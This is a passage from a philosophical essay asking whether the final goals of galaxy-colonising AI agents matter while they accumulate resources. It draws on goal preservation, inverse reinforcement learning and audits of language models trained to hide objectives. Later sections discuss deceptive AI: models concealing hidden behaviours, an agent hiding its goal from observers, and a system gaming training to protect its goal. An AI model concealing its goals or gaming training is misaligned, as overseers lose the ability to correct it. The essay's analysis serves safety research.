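| 1 in a trillion | 1.00000000005 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 49% |
| 1% | 1.6 | 38% |
| 10% | 126 | 0.8% |

If the goal's disadvantage is one part in a trillion, as Shulman guesses, selection has no noticeable effect. The disadvantage would have to be closer to 10% to nearly eliminate the goal. Expansion through space is mostly slower than exponential, which weakens selection further. But a small lead can matter more if whoever reaches a star first keeps it.

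The post doesn't estimate how much extra effort the agent would need, and much of that effort would arise only if the agent judged every decision by its effect on paperclips. It doesn't need to do that while it accumulates resources. It can plan in terms of energy and speed, as its rival does, and consult its final goal only when a decision affects what it could eventually make. lumpenspace anticipates this reply and grants that a paperclip maker can do science "for now", but answers that selection also tests whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and unexpected discoveries. That may be true, but then the danger is that the goal will change by itself, which has little to do with the rival's speed.

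Wanting intelligence for its own sake also slows an agent's growth. Thinking uses energy, so the fastest-growing lineage thinks only as much as growth requires. An agent with intelligence as its final goal would sometimes improve its mind when it could have won more territory by launching another probe. In the discussion under the post, one commenter pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might outcompete very smart ones. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This is a fair answer about ants, but it shows only that intelligence is useful. An agent that valued intelligence purely as a means could defeat the ants just as easily.

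Once agents start spending their resources, their behaviour differs more, so selection has more differences to act on. The post argues that a system which fills space with copies of one object has stopped improving, and that better systems will overrun it. A rival could use a galaxy of paperclips as refined metal. A paperclip maker with neighbours would therefore have to keep some resources for defence for as long as it wanted the paperclips to last, or agree on borders before it started spending. This would leave it less to spend, but would give it no reason to change its final goal.

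lumpenspace regards lock-in as the strongest objection. One agent might win early, remove every rival and keep its goal because nobody is left to compete with it. The post replies that such an agent would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully foresee, so it could never stop needing intelligence. Again, an agent can need something forever without wanting it for its own sake. And if there are no rivals, selection can act only among the agent's own descendants, and only if their goals have come to differ.

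lumpenspace would concede some of the post's argument if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts, or if self-modifying systems protected arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general interest in keeping their options open. The post reports no experiments on either question.

### Copying errors

A goal can still change by chance, even when selection does not favor the change. If radiation damages the goal stored at one star, every star settled from there may inherit the damaged version. If the new goal is also patient and unlimited, the probes will behave as they did before, so competitors will not eliminate it. Biologists call such changes neutral.

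Making the fleet larger does not by itself protect the original goal. Suppose a fleet always has N probes, new copies replace them all once a generation, and each copy has a chance u of carrying an altered goal. Then N × u altered goals appear in each generation, on average. Probes with an altered goal are copied as often as the others, so each new goal has a 1 in N chance of eventually spreading to the whole fleet. Multiplying N × u by 1/N gives the rate at which new goals take over, which is u per generation whatever the size of the fleet. If u is one in a million, a new goal takes over about once every million generations.

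Error correction can reduce u to almost nothing. Suppose the goal takes up 1,000 bits, Arbital's upper limit for a compact goal, and each stored bit has a one in a billion chance of flipping in any year. A single copy then has about a 63% chance of at least one error in a million years. Now suppose that each star keeps three copies, compares them once a year and resets every bit to the majority value.

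1. A bit now changes permanently only if it flips in two of the three copies in the same year. The chance of that is 3 × (10⁻⁹)², or 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.
2. For 1,000 bits, the yearly chance of a permanent error is 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.
3. Over a million years, it is about three in a billion.

The next table extends this to a trillion years and to all the stars within reach.

| Copies at each star | Chance of an error at a given star in a trillion years | Expected number of stars with an error, out of 10²¹ |
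|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically certain | practically all |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 1 in 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 35 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.0000001 |

Nine copies of the goal fit into little more than a kilobyte. The agent also has to protect the software that reads the goal and acts on it. That software might fill an exabyte, but the same level of safety requires only 13 copies of it instead of nine.

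How often the agent compares its copies matters as much as how many it has. If it compared them once a century instead of once a year, errors would become 100 times as frequent with three copies and 10,000 times as frequent with five. The calculation's weakest point is its assumption that the copies fail independently. A mistake in the program that compares them could change all nine at once, and so could a hostile message that the agent accepted at every star. Adding copies doesn't protect against this, so the agent would need different kinds of hardware, independently written checking programs and great caution about instructions from outside.

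### An agent that guards its goal

An agent will take this much trouble only if it wants its goal to last. It has reason to want this because a later self with a different goal would work for something else. Bostrom considered this reason even more basic than self-preservation. A software agent can switch bodies, copy itself and exchange memories, so keeping one particular machine running may not matter to it. The paperclip maker can let a successor replace it, as long as the successor wants paperclips.

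*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the most ambitious claims about how long this could work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The values could be as different as democratic decision-making and reverence for a particular religion. They rely on digital error correction and redundant storage, much as in the example above. They also discuss threats that storage can't remove, including rebellion from within, natural disasters and alien civilizations.

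Their claim is about what technology would allow, so it doesn't imply that anyone will build such institutions or get them right the first time. The blog Cold Takes had also argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, its author lists this among the weakest parts of a longer argument and calls his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

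Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might also change its final goals on purpose. An agent that others don't trust could make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. Rivals negotiating a border between galaxies might well do this. An agent might also want to become a certain kind of agent, as some people want to become more compassionate. And it might delete part of its goal if storing or processing that part took too many resources, given the chance that it would ever matter.

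This last reason may threaten a subtle final goal more than a crude one, even though any accumulator's final goal makes almost no difference for millions of years. The paperclip maker expects to need its rule for counting paperclips eventually, so it would be foolish to delete the rule to save a few bits. The benefactor's account of flourishing might include many provisions for rare cases, and the benefactor could decide to drop some of them if processing them took a lot of computation.

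Land had a different objection to the idea that agents will protect their goals. In a thought experiment well known in AI safety, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he refuses because he doesn't want people to die. Land's version of the pill makes Gandhi far more intelligent but may also change his values, in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thought that a mind should trust greater intelligence to work out what to do, which raises the separate question of whether intelligence is good in itself. Whatever the answer, the example is a problem for goal preservation, because an accumulator that keeps improving itself faces the same choice each time and has to predict a mind cleverer than its own.

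An agent without rivals could improve itself in very small steps. It could try each improvement on an isolated copy, question the copy at length and let an unimproved version of itself veto the change. On Ord's figures, even a thousand years of testing before departure would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by only one part in 5 million. A copy much cleverer than its examiners might still deceive them, but small steps keep the difference in ability narrow. An agent in a close race couldn't wait a thousand years. Competition may therefore endanger final goals mainly by leaving agents too little time to check how each improvement changes them.

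### When the concepts change

Even if the stored goal survives intact, the agent may no longer know what the goal means. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent that changes its ontology, its basic account of what exists, might have to translate its goal into the new ontology. This is sometimes easy. If the paperclip maker discovers that steel is mostly empty space, it can examine the things it used to call paperclips, describe them in terms of particles and forces, and go on wanting the same objects.

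Other discoveries force an agent to choose between interpretations of its goal. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer counts the seconds that each paperclip lasts. Suppose it adopts this goal before it knows about relativity, and then learns that a moving clock runs slow. A paperclip circling at 99% of the speed of light ages about seven times more slowly than one at rest. If paperclips rust away after a thousand years by their own clocks, the moving one lasts about 7,000 years by a clock at rest. The agent has a reason to spend energy on keeping paperclips in rapid motion if it counts seconds by the clock at rest, but not if it counts them by the paperclip's own clock. Both interpretations fit everything the agent wanted before the discovery, and error correction can't resolve the ambiguity because the stored goal doesn't specify which clock to use.

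The benefactor would face many more questions like this. It might have to decide whether two identical simulations of a happy life count as one life or two, or whether a mind that runs for one second every century has a long life or a short one. An agent that wanted to please a god would be in a worse position if it concluded that the god didn't exist, because it would have nothing to translate.

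Taylor generalizes from such cases in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, arguing that greater intelligence affects an agent's values without determining them. The title compares this relationship to that of oblique lines, which are neither parallel nor at right angles to each other. As lumpenspace summarizes her view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. Some of what we call values depends on the agent's concepts, its language and the limits of its computing power, and so changes as its thinking improves.

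lumpenspace goes further and holds, with Land, that the changes all lead towards more intelligence. The relativity example gives no support for that. The paperclip maker has to choose between two ways of counting paperclips, and neither is a step towards wanting intelligence for its own sake. A commenter on Taylor's post drew the practical conclusion that unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values, making AI share ours is as important as ever. Two goals can both change a great deal and remain just as far apart.

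An agent could try to settle the hard cases by asking its earlier self. Finnveden and colleagues suggest preserving entire minds, either human minds copied into software or newly designed ones, and consulting them about unforeseen situations. The paperclip maker could start a saved copy of itself, explain relativity and ask which seconds it meant. It could use a fresh copy for every question, so no copy had time to drift.

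But the copy has to learn the new physics before it can answer, and learning may change what it wants. The agent could run a thousand copies, explain the physics to them in different ways and compare their answers. If nearly all agreed, it would have good reason to think the answer was already implicit in its old goal. If they split evenly, the old goal probably didn't settle the question, and the agent could choose either answer without going against it. So changes in concepts seem more likely to make a goal unclear in some cases than to replace it with an unrelated one, and the paperclip maker will still make paperclips whichever seconds it counts.

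### Valuing the means for itself

The goal may also be slightly wrong before the wait begins. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study an agent whose designers want it to value only an end, but which also places a little value on a means to that end.

The model has three states: the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. At each step in the common state, an agent that tries to move on has only a small probability, ε, of reaching the instrumental goal. The designers lose 1 point for each step the agent spends there. From the instrumental goal, the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which is worth a large number of points, M. It then returns to the common state. The agent's task is to get the highest average score per step over an endless future.

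Suppose M is 1,000 and ε is one in a thousand. An agent that always moves on spends nearly all its time in the common state but collects 1,000 points about once every thousand steps. Now suppose it mistakenly assigns 50 points per step to being at the instrumental goal, a twentieth of the terminal goal's value.

| What the agent does | Average score by the designers' standard | Average score by the agent's standard |
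|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 0.997 | 1.05 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 50 |

The agent travels to the instrumental goal and stays there forever, which is the worst possible outcome for its designers. The mistake doesn't have to be nearly as large as 50 points. Staying gives an average of x points per step by the agent's standard, and always moving on gives (εx + εM)/(1 + 2ε), so staying is better whenever

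x > εM/(1 + ε)

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.999 points, about a thousandth of the value of the end. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this model. They describe the agent's faulty scores as a blend of each state's real worth and what the designers can expect to gain from being there. If the second part stays above a fixed minimum, however small, the agent will choose the worst outcome once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

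They also explain how an agent could acquire such a mistake. AI developers often train systems on people's choices, which depend partly on the consequences people expect. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common training method assumes that people judge each step only on its own merits. If they also consider its consequences, the method can teach the system to value the step itself.

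Simple systems have already behaved like this. In a 2018 experiment that Marklund and colleagues describe, an agent was trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned measure of success. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In a 1998 experiment, an agent that earned rewards for steering a bicycle closer to a target learned to ride around the target endlessly. A method from 1999 can prevent this circling by rewarding an agent for progress and taking the reward back when it loses ground, so that riding in circles earns nothing.

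The three-state model applies only loosely to accumulation, and the paper leaves a more general theorem to future work. But the paper identifies two conditions that make an agent vulnerable, and a patient accumulator can easily meet both. It can't often visit the states with the highest reward, and it can stay as long as it likes in states that are useful but not rewarding. For example, it can use a joule of energy to support a happy life only once, but can keep that joule in reserve for billions of years.

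Suppose a benefactor that has finished expanding assigns a value of 1 to spending a joule on happy lives and a tiny value h to each year it keeps a joule in reserve. If its annual discount rate is d, keeping the joule forever is worth h/d. If h is greater than d, this is more than the value of spending the joule, so the benefactor will never spend its reserves. At a discount rate of one in a billion, it will hoard forever if it values a year of holding a joule at more than a billionth of the value of using it. A low discount rate makes a long accumulation phase worthwhile, but it also means that placing even a very slight value on holding resources can stop the benefactor from ever spending them. With a fixed deadline, it would still spend them, but only at the last possible moment.

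Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer is much less likely to make this mistake. It values each second that a paperclip exists, so a finished paperclip keeps producing value, as a reserve does for the hoarder. It will turn its metal into paperclips unless it values a kilogram of raw metal at least as much as a kilogram of paperclips. Agents whose final good gets used up are the most likely to make the mistake.

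This is a more plausible route to Land's outcome than selection. It requires only a small training error of a kind that simple systems already show, and it doesn't depend on rivals or on any disadvantage to having a goal. While both are accumulating resources, a benefactor with the error would look exactly like one without it. Goal preservation wouldn't help either, because the agent would treat its fondness for full reserves as one of the things it wanted and protect it with the same nine copies.

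## Whether a goal that does not show still matters

An agent that will hoard resources forever and one that will someday fill galaxies with people can do the same things for a billion years. Calling their final goals irrelevant until they start spending could mean that the goals don't help predict what the agents do, that the agents' behavior gives no evidence of their goals, that the goals don't explain the behavior, or that the goals make no difference to how good the future is. The argument about accumulators supports these claims to very different degrees.

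### Forecasting without the goal

Forecasting a chess program's exact moves requires playing as well as it does, but anyone can forecast that it will beat a beginner. Arbital treats this as a general feature of very capable agents with known goals: observers become surer of the result and less sure of the steps. When an agent is accumulating resources for an unknown goal, observers can't forecast the result, but they can forecast some of the steps in broad terms. For example, they could be fairly confident that the agent would choose gathering more resources later over never gathering any again.

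Narrower forecasts are much less safe. It is a good guess that an agent will gather metal, but a bad guess that it will do so with pickaxes. To predict a method, the forecaster has to believe that no better one exists, not just that it would work. A traveller could reach San Francisco with a $20,000 plane ticket, for example, but a $400 ticket would do just as well. It is easier to believe that an agent has no better option than gathering resources than to believe that it has no better option than a particular machine.

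Even a broad forecast can fail in special cases. A chess program usually protects its pawns, so a spectator might think it valued them for their own sake until it sacrificed one to reach checkmate. Similarly, someone who thought the paperclip maker valued metal for its own sake would be surprised when it burned a planet's worth to launch its probes.

An observer can broadly forecast how an agent will behave before it spends its resources without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. To forecast when the spending will start, the observer also needs to know how patient the agent is and how quickly its returns diminish. The observer needs to know what the agent ultimately wants only to forecast what it will do after that.

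### What conduct reveals

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, an observer multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how likely the evidence is under each. If a paperclip maker and a benefactor are equally likely to build Dyson swarms, that ratio is 1, and the odds stay the same however many swarms the observer sees.

An agent's behavior can still reveal what kind of goal it has. Suppose an easily satisfied agent would hoard resources with a probability of 0.1 and a maximizer would certainly hoard them. If the two kinds of agent are equally likely at first, then after the agent hoards, the odds are 10 to 1 that it is a maximizer. The table splits the maximizers into two groups and uses invented starting probabilities.

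| What the agent might be | Before it hoards | Chance that it would hoard | After it hoards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited paperclip maker | 10% | 100% | 18% |
| Unlimited benefactor | 40% | 100% | 73% |
| Easily satisfied agent | 50% | 10% | 9% |

The benefactor is four times as likely as the paperclip maker both before and after the observation. But the probability of a paperclip maker has nearly doubled, so the observer has more reason to worry, even though they have learned nothing that distinguishes one maximizer from the other.

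An observer's odds between two goals stay fixed only if both goals make the agent's conduct exactly equally likely. If each of a thousand independent observations is 1% more likely under one goal than the other, together they multiply the odds in favor of that goal by about 21,000. A very long shared phase therefore gives the agent more time in which its goal barely shows, but it also gives an observer more time to notice small differences.

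Computer scientists have a matching result in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies rewards and a system learns behaviour that earns them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given behaviour is the best. That set may be infinite. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that no number of demonstrations can distinguish between two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour.

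Their theorem about agents that always act optimally applies well to the accumulators. Such an agent's behaviour limits what its rewards can be in the situations it visits. Elsewhere the rewards could be almost anything, as long as they aren't high enough that the agent would have gone there instead. During the accumulation phase, neither agent has visited a galaxy of paperclips or a galaxy of people, so watching an agent gather metal shows only that it would rather wait than make either galaxy now.

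*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more drastic result, which applies when observers also don't know how well an agent plans. They then can't divide its behaviour into a unique goal and method of pursuing it, even if they prefer simple explanations. An agent that hoards galaxies might be a superb planner that wants paperclips, or it might want to own nothing and get every decision wrong. The argument rules out the second possibility for the two imaginary agents by stipulating that they plan well, but an observer of a real agent would have to assume that it does.

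Skalse and colleagues add that ambiguity about a goal is harmless when every goal that fits the evidence leads to the same result for the intended use. A rival that wants to copy the agent's mining methods can ignore its goal, but someone deciding whether to let it launch its probes needs to know what the goal is. A change in circumstances can also make harmless ambiguity harmful. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the value of an action can depend on where it leads, an observer who infers rewards under one set of physical rules may learn nothing about situations in which those rules have changed. An observer who had modeled the agent perfectly during a billion years of growth might therefore not know what it would do when growth stopped.

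### Changing the choices

These limits apply to someone who watches an agent in a single environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose several environments and watch the same agent in each. The right choice of environments can distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reports that two environments with different dynamics and discount factors are typically enough. Some ambiguity always remains. An agent that assigns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four outcomes makes the same choices everywhere as one that assigns 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but these rewards differ only in scale and zero point. No experiment can rule out an agent that cares about nothing, since it might happen to behave in any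 way.

Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), give a simple procedure for finding the rewards when the observer can also add rewards of its own:

1. In each situation, the agent can stay or move to a reference situation with a value of zero.
2. The observer attaches a known penalty to staying, say 0.5.
3. If the agent stays anyway, the situation is worth at least 0.5 to it. If it leaves, the situation is worth at most 0.5.
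4. The observer changes the penalty and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values each time.

Ten rounds are enough to find each value to within 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the same ten rounds cover every situation.

An observer could test an accumulator like this by offering it finished goods in exchange for metal. In the toy calculation at the start of the argument, a tonne of metal grew into 1,024 tonnes over a thousand years. A paperclip maker that plans to spend its stock then should reject 1,000 tonnes of paperclips for a tonne of metal and accept 1,100. A benefactor would also accept 1,100 if it could melt the paperclips down, so the offer must forbid melting, and the benefactor will then refuse however many paperclips it is offered.

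The procedure assumes that the agent treats each choice as a separate task. A far-sighted agent might refuse a good offer because accepting would reveal its goal and lead people to stop it. Refusing means giving up what was offered, so the observer can make hiding less attractive by offering more. If someone offered the paperclip maker more paperclips than it could ever make, it would have no reason to hide. But only someone far richer than the agent could make that offer believable, and someone that rich would have little to fear from the agent.

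When nobody chooses the tests, an observer may keep forecasting an agent's behaviour correctly without ever finding its goal. Amin and colleagues consider a learner that faces the same task repeatedly. After one demonstration, it can keep copying the right behaviour without knowing why it is right. It makes mistakes only when a new kind of task comes up, and it learns from them. Learning this way is fine for a machine that is learning to drive, but someone watching an agent accumulate resources might not see a new kind of task until the agent starts spending them.

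Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, use worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before it reveals its goal. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of ten squares and then turns left towards one goal or right towards another. The worst-case distinctiveness is 10. If someone opens a door two squares along that gives a shorter route to the left-hand goal, an agent with that goal will take it. An agent that walks past the door reveals that it wants the other goal, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 2.

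Kasumba and colleagues trained a program to predict how long an agent can act before its goal becomes clear, and used the predictions to decide which squares of a grid to block or open. The phase in which agents with different final goals behave alike is the same kind of delay on an enormous scale. Their method doesn't require agents to plan perfectly, and in an experiment with human participants it produced layouts that made people's goals easier to recognize. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) also describes redesigns that keep goals private, and a powerful agent could arrange its own surroundings in that way. People would have to build in the choices that reveal an agent's goal while they still controlled the environment.

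### Evidence besides conduct

Someone who can examine how an agent came about may not need to wait for it to act. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested this on a language model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained the language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. They also trained the language model not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the language model with behavioural tests, tools for interpreting its internal workings and analysis of its training data.

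Several teams found the hidden objective and the biases it exploited. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. So people can find a goal that a system has learned to conceal, but the most useful evidence came from records of its training. The builders of an accumulator might have such records, but an alien who came across its probes a million years later would not.

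Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more cases in *AuditBench*. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The table shows how often it succeeded with one tool besides ordinary chat.

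| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Reading summaries of tests by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with help from a second AI | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with the same help | 58.0% |

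The last two tools take the model out of the role of assistant, in which it has learned to keep its secret. Tools that examine or change the model's internal workings did worse than the best of the others. The results also depended heavily on the training method. Having models continue plain text exposed over 80% of the behaviours they had learned from documents describing those behaviours. The advantage of the best tools largely disappeared when models had instead learned from example conversations and then gone through the stricter of two kinds of training against confession.

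The hidden behaviours in these tests appear in what the models say, at least in the right circumstances. The investigator often found flattery, for example, just by chatting. An accumulator's goal, by contrast, might affect nothing it did for millions of years, so an auditor would have to find it in the agent's memory or its history. The experiments support the claim that people can look for goals in those places, but they don't show that people could find the goal of a system much cleverer than themselves.

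Some people who write about AI risk think the problem already arises in training. Suppose a system has a long-term goal, knows it is in training and expects its developers to change it if it scores badly. It then has a reason to get the highest score it can, whether it wants paperclips or anything else. Since training adjusts a system according to its score, training would not push the system towards the goal its developers intended. This is the shared strategy on a small scale, and it depends on similar premises. The system must already care about what happens after training and plan well enough to act on that. Even then, the system might fail to protect its goal, because further training could still change how it thinks and what it wants.

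### Why the agent accumulates

Every passenger on a plane has bought a ticket, but hardly anyone enjoys buying tickets. Arbital uses this example, much as Bostrom used tax returns, to show that an agent can gather resources without a separate desire for them. Most of the passengers would have kept their money if a friend had offered to fly them for free.

The paperclip maker gathers metal because it expects to end up with more paperclips, and it would stop if gathering no longer had that effect. Suppose a visitor offers it more lasting paperclips than it could ever make, in return for everything it owns. It accepts and stops gathering. The benefactor turns down that offer but would accept a similar offer of flourishing lives. An agent that wanted resources for their own sake would refuse both. The three agents therefore have different reasons for acting, even while they build identical mines.

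The agent would have built the same mine if it had wanted people instead of paperclips. One could object that the paperclips therefore explain nothing, and that the mine exists because the agent wants as much as possible of something and can wait. This is a better explanation of why accumulators resemble each other than any that mentions paperclips. But it doesn't explain why this agent would accept one offer and refuse another, or why its probes store a rule for counting paperclips.

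Amin and Singh count two reward functions as equivalent only if they lead to the same choices in every possible environment. By that standard, the paperclip maker and the benefactor have different goals from the first day, just as a glass is more fragile than a steel cup even if nobody ever drops it. The difference between their goals might not show in their actual surroundings for a million years.

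### What the futures are worth

Suppose two agents each gather fuel for a million years, use up a millionth of it in the process, and then use the rest in a single year, one for paperclips and the other for people. Their futures are alike until that last year, when 99.9999% of the fuel goes to different ends. If happy lives are what matters, we can learn almost nothing about how good either future is from the million years before.

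The shared phase might also contain happy lives, such as those of contented digital workers. But if a joule supports as much happiness in one phase as in the other, the workers account for at most a millionth of the total. To give the shared phase more weight, someone has to value things that don't grow with the amount of fuel, and scientific discovery might be one. If the agents learn nearly everything there is to learn about physics before they start spending, a person who cared only about discovery would find the two futures about equally good. That person would have reason to be indifferent between the goals because of what they value, not because of how long the agents act alike.

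People may also have to judge the futures early. Accumulators that copy each other's strategies tend to keep the shares they started with, so a decision about which agents to build could settle what most galaxies will contain long before any agent makes paperclips. Suppose the benefactor's future is worth 100, the paperclip maker's is worth 0, and a future in which people stop the agent is worth 30. Letting the agent go ahead is better than stopping it only if there is more than a 30% chance that it is the benefactor. If both would behave the same way while people can still stop them, watching the agent doesn't improve the decision. People would have to rely on what they already knew about the agent or learn about it by other means.

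### Caring only about the next century

Someone who cares only about the next hundred years can reasonably say that none of this matters to them. They may care about particular people, such as their children and grandchildren, and not about galaxies in a million years. If both accumulators would take the Earth apart within decades, that person has the same reason to fear either one.

Even a low discount rate can produce a similar attitude. About 10²¹ stars are within reach, but at a discount rate of 0.005% a year, using all of them a million years from now counts for less than using one star today. Someone who accepts that rate should care more about what happens to our Sun in the next few years than about whether the rest of the reachable universe eventually fills with people or paperclips.

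Someone who doesn't care about strangers in the distant future won't be persuaded by moral objections to discounting future lives simply because they come later. A better reply is that an agent's goal can matter within the century. A benefactor that gives weight to living people might spare the Earth, while a paperclip maker wouldn't. The agents may start spending their resources at home once the probes have left, so people alive today could see the difference. This person can ignore what the agents want for distant galaxies, but still has to ask whether an agent's goal includes the people who already exist.

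The two agents are nearly equally dangerous only if neither protects living people. In that case, someone who cares mainly about the near future would want neither and would prefer an agent with a small, limited goal, which is still a preference about final goals.

### Intelligence as the good

Land had a more ambitious reason not to worry about the difference. He held that the growth of intelligence is good in itself, so what looks like endless preparation would already be the point. As in his version of the Gandhi pill, he trusted greater intelligence to work out what to do. Someone who protects their present values by refusing to think further must still rely on thinking to decide that those values deserve protection. In his view, even a confused attempt to become more intelligent is good, because it improves the mind that makes it. lumpenspace adds that the growth of intelligence is the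 only known process that can create new value, whereas paperclips are dead matter.

This is partly right. Most people revise their values when they think about them, and usually regard the revised ones as better, so it would be odd to want to freeze the values one has now. But trusting a better thinker to find out what is right assumes that it is trying to. The paperclip maker thinks extremely well about how to make paperclips, and making it cleverer would give us more paperclips but no better moral advice.

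Arbital warns against treating a useful strategy as valuable in itself. Early research helps with almost any goal, but it would be strange to treat it as the purpose of life. Every accumulator wants intelligence, which shows that intelligence is useful to all of them, but the same is true of energy. Land would need another reason to think that intelligence is good in itself and energy isn't.

In an online discussion of his view, one critic suggested that greater human intelligence is good because it is part of a human life. A defender asked why it should be good only in a human life, and said they might value dogs as much as people if dogs were as clever. That is a fair challenge to anyone who values only human minds. But a clever dog can also suffer, enjoy itself and care about others, so the example doesn't show that its intelligence would be valuable without these capacities, all of which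 an accumulator might lack.

Even if Land is right about what is good, final goals still matter. The paperclip maker increases its intelligence only while that helps it make paperclips, and then turns its computers into paperclips along with everything else. By Land's standard, this is a disaster. A benefactor whose people went on learning would do better, and an agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake would probably do best. Land could be indifferent between the three agents only until they started to spend their resources, which is also when someone who values happy lives would see the difference.

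Even an agent that valued only the growth of intelligence would eventually reach the physical limits on expansion and discovery, and would then have nothing left to do. An agent that valued using its intelligence would have to decide what to think about.
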